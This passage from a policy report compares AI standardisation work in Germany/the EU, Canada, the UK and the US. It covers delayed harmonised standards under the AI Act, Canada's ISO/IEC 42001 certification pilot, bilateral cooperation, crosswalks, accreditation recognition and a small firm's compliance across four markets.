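The standards for those other articles are late. In its annual report for 2025, the DIN committee for information technology blamed the delay on difficulty in reaching consensus and said that the Commission's deadline could not be met. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional steps that the boards of CEN and CENELEC took in October 2025. The boards asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and they allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its first vote. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

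These steps save months, but national committees lose their last chance to reject a text, and the newcomers DIN worked to recruit can hardly join a group reserved for people who were already active.

At least some of the standards now look as if they will miss the target. An overview from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, issued after EN 18286 came out, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The risk management standard and the first part of the trustworthiness standard were still drafts. The published documents include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, which do little to help a firm that has to prove its software complies. EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act's high-risk rules.

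The delay was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose preamble lists late standards among the reasons compliance had become harder than expected. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the loan software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products.

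Harmonised standards are voluntary, but certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied them. Under the amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or specifications issued by the Commission, for all the Act's requirements on the AI system itself. EN 18286 doesn't meet this condition because it covers the company's duties rather than the AI system itself. Until the other standards are available, such a manufacturer would need an outside assessor, which is expensive.

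### Canada starts with data

Canada's roadmap covered data governance, the rules for collecting, sharing and using data. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) set up a collaborative in 2019, after the government's Digital Charter called for standards in this area. More than 220 people took part, including representatives of Indigenous organisations. The country's chief statistician, Anil Arora, chaired it with Philip Dawson of the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that offers AI certification.

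The Standards Council of Canada's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* credits its method to ANSI, which had run similar projects for 15 years. Four working groups covered the foundations of data governance, data collection, data access, and the analysis and commercial use of data. They tested their ideas on practical cases, such as weaknesses in health data, open banking and tracking food through the supply chain, and reduced hundreds of issues to 35 recommendations. AI came in mainly under ethics, where participants wanted standards to help make machine-learning tools fair and explainable. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, marked the launch in June 2021 (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne marks the launch of the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative*, 2021).

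Canadian gaps are harder to trace to an outcome than German ones, because SCC does not appear to have published a progress report like DIN's. The best candidate for a gap that has been filled concerns trust. The roadmap called for standards that would let people know that those who use their data do so properly and respect their privacy. A national standard on responsible data stewardship, CAN/DGSI 100-7, was published in 2023 and revised in 2026. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada* states that the institute's committee on data governance prepared the text. The standard's subject matches the gap, but no public source confirms that the roadmap prompted it.

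SCC extended the collaborative to AI in 2023. The 2021 federal budget had given SCC C$8.6 million over five years for AI standardisation, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Standards Council of Canada's AI Program (AI and Data Governance Standardization)*.

### A rehearsal for AI audits

In 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was final, SCC, Canada's accreditation body, ran a pilot to find out how auditors could work with the draft. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, by Sartoretto, gives SCC's own account of the pilot. Auditors on one track assessed how an organisation managed its AI, while reviewers on a second track assessed individual AI products and services under the rules for product certification. SCC wanted to see how a company's controls connect to evidence about what it sells.

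ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, took part in the second track with software that suggests what staff should discuss next with a customer. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* reports that the institute adapted its certification questions to the software, then reviewed and scored ATB's answers and documents. FAIRLY AI, a company, helped test the controls that needed more expertise. The software received a provisional certificate.

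The pilot was an easy test. ATB was a member of the institute that assessed it, and the institute had helped ATB build its responsible AI practice. The institute also called ATB an ideal candidate because it was so well prepared. Accreditation is meant partly to catch such close ties between assessor and client. The pilot could show that the procedure was workable, but not that it would detect a badly built system.

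The lessons SCC drew are more useful than the certificate. Auditors need a complete inventory of an organisation's AI systems and a record of where the data came from. They must also assess the risks of models the organisation rents. Above all, SCC concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design and that riskier uses need an additional sector-specific scheme, with criteria auditors can test and rules for how many cases to sample. Certifiers in forestry and food safety already work this way. For loan software, such a scheme might specify which fairness measure to use and how many applications an auditor must check, which neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework does.

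In 2025 SCC accredited MHM Advisory, its first certification firm for ISO/IEC 42001. Rather than wait for the final text of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard that DIN counts towards its first recommendation, SCC used the draft. The firm then had to move to the published version. Its principal, Jose Costa, warned of cheap certificates from unaccredited firms. The warning is sound, although Costa has a commercial interest in making it. SCC mentions further applicants but does not say how many organisations hold a certificate.

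### Training and a standard on accessibility

In May 2025 SCC and Statistics Canada opened an online platform for learning about AI and data governance standards ("SCC's hub"). It has a similar purpose to the British Hub and is meant mainly for small firms. No figures on its use appear to be public, so there is even less evidence of its effect than there was for the British Hub after six months.

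Canada has also written its own standard, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which the federal body Accessibility Standards Canada published in December 2025 and SCC approved as a national standard. It is meant to help organisations design AI that people with disabilities can use and that does not exclude them. For instance, software that scores job interviews by eye contact could reject a blind applicant however well she answers. According to Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, most members of the committee that wrote the standard were people with disabilities or from other disadvantaged groups.

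### What the 2026 strategy promised

The five years of funding for SCC's AI work ended in March 2026. In June the government promised in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) to renew it, but gave no amount. The same list of actions sets aside C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The strategy also commits the government to promoting the accessibility standard, which is weaker than requiring anyone to follow it.

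The most ambitious promise is a Canada Trusted AI Certification, which would help people recognise trustworthy AI products. SCC's accreditation programme doesn't yet provide this. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation, so a product label would have to build on the pilot's second track, which ended in a provisional certificate for one piece of software.

Little seems to have happened since June. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Trust through Governance* still calls the programme "proposed" and asks the government to include an ethical impact assessment. There is no sign yet of criteria, a starting date or a body to run the programme. Canada also has no general AI law that could make certification compulsory. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, notes that the strategy mentions no replacement for the abandoned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

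### Two reasons to use a standard

Suppose a firm in Frankfurt and a firm in Toronto both sell loan-screening software. From December 2027 the Frankfurt firm must comply with the AI Act, so it has a legal reason to follow the standards that German experts help to write. A bank may ask the Toronto firm for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which gives the firm a commercial reason to get one. If the Toronto firm also wants to sell in the EU, the certificate may help it organise its work, but it doesn't create a presumption that the firm complies with Article 17 of the Act.

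The Toronto firm has been able to start sooner because SCC could accredit a certifier on the basis of a draft without anyone else's consent. A harmonised standard needs agreement among the national bodies of more than 30 countries and then the Commission's approval. But if Canadian banks don't ask for certificates, the Toronto firm has little reason to pay for one.

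## How do the four programmes cooperate, and where do they duplicate or diverge?

A firm that sells AI in several countries saves work if those countries use the same standards and accept the same evidence. The four programmes help with this to very different degrees. Their staff meet often, but these meetings don't commit the programmes to anything. SCC has borrowed an idea from the Hub. BSI and SCC have also signed an agreement, which is the firmest known commitment between any two of the organisations involved.

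### Meetings and panels

During the pilot, the Hub's partners were in contact with NIST, SCC and VDE, the German electrotechnical association behind DKE. Taylor and colleagues list these contacts but report no results from them.

Contact between the UK and Canadian programmes is the easiest to trace. In five-minute agenda slots at a BSI webinar in 2023, one SCC manager described the pilot of ISO/IEC 42001 certification and another described Canada's new AI collaborative. The AI Standards Hub then referred its members to *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a white paper that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute had written for SCC. The Hub and the Canadian collaborative also featured in a workshop at that year's Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting (summarised in Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards*, 2023).

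The Hub has since held two summits of its own. The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists speakers from NIST, SCC and Germany's measurement institute, PTB, at the London summit in March 2025. In Glasgow a year later, NIST, SCC and NPL joined a Singaporean official on a panel about how each country tests AI systems. The subject was well chosen, because none of these countries has an agreed way to test AI and methods are easier to align before a committee has fixed them, but the panel lasted only 50 minutes. The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* (2026) lists nobody from DIN, DKE or PTB, although the chair of the European committee JTC 21 spoke.

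Jesse Dunietz, who co-wrote NIST's plan for global engagement, attended both summits. Such repeated contact probably makes it easier to find allies for a proposal in SC 42. No public record links either summit to a change in a standard.

A wider meeting took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025). At the meeting, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, issued the Seoul Statement. The first of its four commitments, as ITU lists them, is to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, which means considering how a system affects people as well as how it performs. The commitments reach BSI, ANSI, DIN and SCC only through their membership of ISO and IEC, and NIST is a member of neither.

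### A borrowed idea and a signed agreement

BSI's *Canada–UK standards bodies extend cooperation to 2028* (2026) states that the Hub "informed" SCC's hub. BSI helps run the Hub and has an interest in showing that others imitate it, but older evidence supports the claim. In January 2023, more than two years before SCC's hub appeared, the Schwartz Reisman Institute held up the Hub as a model and suggested that Canada create a single hub of its own.

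When the institute gave that advice, the Hub was three months old and its evaluation had not begun. The institute had no results to go on, and recommended the model because it would address the recognised problem of scattered information and duplicated work. SCC's decision to copy the Hub therefore shows that the idea was attractive, but not that it worked.

BSI and SCC renewed their cooperation agreement on 4 February 2026, under the chapter on technical barriers to trade in the Canada–UK trade agreement. BSI describes the same duties for both sides. They will:

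- work together in ISO and IEC;
- share "horizon scans", early surveys of what is coming, on AI and digital priorities;
- give businesses clear information about AI standards;
- coordinate with other national standards bodies.

The early surveys could be the most useful part, because they would give BSI time to find experts for a Canadian proposal before it reaches SC 42. But the announcement mentions no joint AI standard, budget, target or promise to vote together, so it would be hard to judge in 2028 whether either side had failed to do its part.

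The agreement also covers sustainability and the net zero transition, and it belongs to BSI, not the Hub. The Hub may find it hard to sign a similar agreement. One interviewee and one partner told Taylor and colleagues that the Hub's complex legal structure had slowed formal partnerships.

### What became of the larger proposals

Respondents to the pilot evaluation suggested a more ambitious International AI Standards Network, which the Hub would convene and serve as secretariat, to link similar initiatives in partner countries. Taylor and colleagues recorded the idea but did not adopt it. They recommended refining the Hub's international strategy and suggested that DSIT help connect the Hub with British delegations in standards bodies.

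The Schwartz Reisman Institute put the United States and the EU first for Canada, because large markets have the most influence over standards and Canadian firms need access to those markets. It treated BSI mainly as one of several bodies to consult.

| Proposal | Source | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| International network run by the Hub | Responses reported by Taylor and colleagues | No sign of a network; the Hub holds summits |
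| A Canadian hub on the British model | Schwartz Reisman Institute | Opened in May 2025 |
| One certification scheme for both management systems and products, developed with European bodies | Schwartz Reisman Institute | SCC tested both types of certification at home; no joint scheme appears to exist |
| Canadian pilots of the AI RMF, with the lessons passed to NIST | Schwartz Reisman Institute | No public sign of them |
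| A table linking the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, made with NIST | Schwartz Reisman Institute | The table exists, but Microsoft made it |

SCC could open a hub without anyone else's consent, and Microsoft could write a table alone, but the proposals that needed two countries to share control have apparently made no progress. The one formal agreement renewed an old relationship and commits neither side to much.

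### Common texts and translation tables

Much of the practical cooperation takes place in SC 42, whether or not the national programmes work together directly. ISO/IEC 42001 is the best example. Canada proposed it, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, and the member countries negotiated the text. UKAS and SCC now both use ISO/IEC 42006 to accredit the firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, so auditors in London and Toronto work from the same documents, although UKAS and SCC ran separate pilots.

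Germany and the UK also work together in JTC 21, since BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after Britain left the EU. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, ISO and CEN share work and give priority to international standards, but Europe may write its own where it needs something that doesn't yet exist. The Schwartz Reisman Institute expected these European standards to be mostly detailed ones for particular sectors. That forecast was at least partly wrong, because EN 18286 covers quality management for high-risk AI in every sector. JTC 21 has not finished adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists it as an unpublished draft that went out for comment in November 2025.

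The AI RMF is outside this system because NIST wrote it alone. Crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to those of another, fill some of the gap. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 matches the AI RMF's subcategory on fairness as follows:

| AI RMF | Final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias and document the results | B.5.4: assess the system's impact on individuals and groups; B.5.5: assess its impact on society |

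A company that has done the work for B.5.4 can reuse much of it for Measure 2.11. The two texts cover the same subject but don't necessarily require the same thing. For example, a company could describe how its software might harm older applicants, which is relevant to B.5.4, without measuring how often the software rejects them.

The table also contains mistakes, labelling clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, and listing Govern 5.2 twice. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names Microsoft as the table's provider and states that a listing does not imply endorsement. INCITS, whose AI committee prepares American positions for SC 42, has supplied newer crosswalks. One of these, *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), covers the international guidance on AI risk management. Organisations in Singapore, Japan and South Korea have also supplied crosswalks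 between the AI RMF and their national guidance. NIST lists none from a British, German or Canadian body.

### Whose certificate counts abroad

Mutual recognition is meant to spare companies from getting certified again in each country. Accreditation bodies from other countries check UKAS against ISO/IEC 17011, a standard for accreditors. If UKAS passes, they treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own.

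The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for certification until the end of 2025. A new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), has since taken it over. Existing recognition continues without interruption, according to Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026).

Certificates can be recognised at different levels, and the level matters for ISO/IEC 42001. IAF (2025) explains that certificates under a main scope, such as management system certification, are "equally reliable" because the certification firms all meet the same standard. Certificates under a sub-scope are "equivalent" because the certified companies also meet the same standard. IAF's *Annex 1*, which gives the position at the end of 2024, lists a sub-scope for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, but none for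 ISO/IEC 42001.

Coverage has grown unevenly since then. The Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation included AI management systems among its recognised scopes as of September 2025, according to APAC (2026). The American accreditor ANAB has signed both the global and the Asia-Pacific arrangements, but ANAB's *International Recognition* listed no AI sub-scope under either in August 2026. Global ACI may have added one by now. Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates therefore appear to benefit from general trust in the certification firm, while specific recognition of AI certificates still appears incomplete.

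BSI's multiple accreditations suggest that one is not always enough in practice. By March 2026, UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditor RvA had all accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI (2026) advertised that it was the first firm with all three accreditations. BSI would have had less reason to get the other two if every buyer accepted UKAS's, though some customers may simply prefer a familiar national mark.

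### A small firm in four markets

Suppose a 40-person firm in Leeds wants to sell its CV-ranking software in the UK, Canada, the United States and Germany. It writes the policies and risk assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and obtains a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier.

It also tests the software on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications. The software shortlists 200 of the men (20%) and 150 of the women (15%), so women's selection rate is 75% of men's. The firm can use this one result in its impact assessment for ISO/IEC 42001, in its records for Measure 2.11 and in its technical evidence for Europe.

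| Market | What the firm can reuse | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| UK | The certificate and the test results | Answer buyers' questions about the product and comply with equality law |
| Canada | Probably the certificate, if the buyer accepts UKAS's accreditation | Meet any extra requirements of the buyer, such as the Canadian accessibility standard |
| United States | Policies and test results, rearranged with the crosswalk | Explain or fix the gap, which falls below the four-fifths rule of thumb; support a bias audit for customers in New York City |
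| Germany | Policies, risk records and test results, as raw material | Show from December 2027 that the software meets the AI Act |

The Schwartz Reisman Institute notes that in 2021 New York City passed a requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools. An audit of a firm's management cannot replace a bias audit, because a bias auditor has to examine the tool's results.

Germany requires the most new work. The AI Act classes software that filters job applications as high-risk and sets requirements for the system, including its data, accuracy and human oversight. A certificate for the firm's management does not by itself show that the software meets these requirements. The AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* makes the same distinction, which carries weight because the consortium promotes the standard and would gain if the certificate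 were enough.

The certificate also does not create a legal presumption of compliance, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 in the Official Journal. The firm could decide under its own risk criteria that the 75% ratio is acceptable, document its reasons and perhaps keep its certificate, but a German authority would not have to accept that decision.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute feared that diverging standards would force a Canadian start-up to build two versions of its product. The Leeds firm can probably sell the same software everywhere, but it has to prove different things about it in different markets. A large company can assign a separate team to each market, but in a firm of 40 the same two or three people may have to do all the work. The institute's proposed joint certification scheme would have helped them most, because a single process would have covered both the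 firm and its software.

### Three places to look up a standard

A small firm that wants to find out which standards exist can use the Hub's database, SCC's hub or, since July 2025, an international database led by ITU, with ISO and IEC among its partners.

According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the three international bodies proposed that database in October 2024, after the UN's Global Digital Compact had called for an exchange of information on AI standards. It opened with more than 700 standards and reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). By June 2026, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* reported more than 870. The Hub listed 346 standards at the end of its pilot, but that figure dates from 2023 and ITU also counts technical reports, so the numbers do not show which catalogue is more complete today.

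ITU and the Hub overlap in more than their catalogues, since both also offer news and training. ITU sorts standards by industry and by the human activity that the AI takes over. A UK government representative spoke on the panel that launched ITU's catalogue.

Separate catalogues of the same international standards are hard to justify. Each site has to update its entry whenever a draft moves forward, and an outdated entry may mislead users. The Schwartz Reisman Institute applied this reasoning to the NIST and OECD catalogue of AI tools and metrics. It advised Canada to use and promote that catalogue, and perhaps add guidance to it, instead of building its own.

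Yet the institute also recommended a Canadian hub, and the two recommendations are compatible. The Leeds firm can use a global database to find out that a draft on testing exists, but the database is less suited to explaining how to send a comment to ART/1 before the British deadline, or what a British regulator expects. A Canadian firm needs the corresponding help from SCC. National hubs can also run workshops for people who have never seen a draft standard.

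It would make sense for ITU to maintain the common list and for the Hub and SCC's hub to add information on local law, training and how people in each country can join the committees. There is no public evidence that the three share data in this way. BSI and SCC have already promised to give businesses clear information about AI standards, so they could start by writing a single guide to ISO/IEC 42001 and publishing it on both sites.
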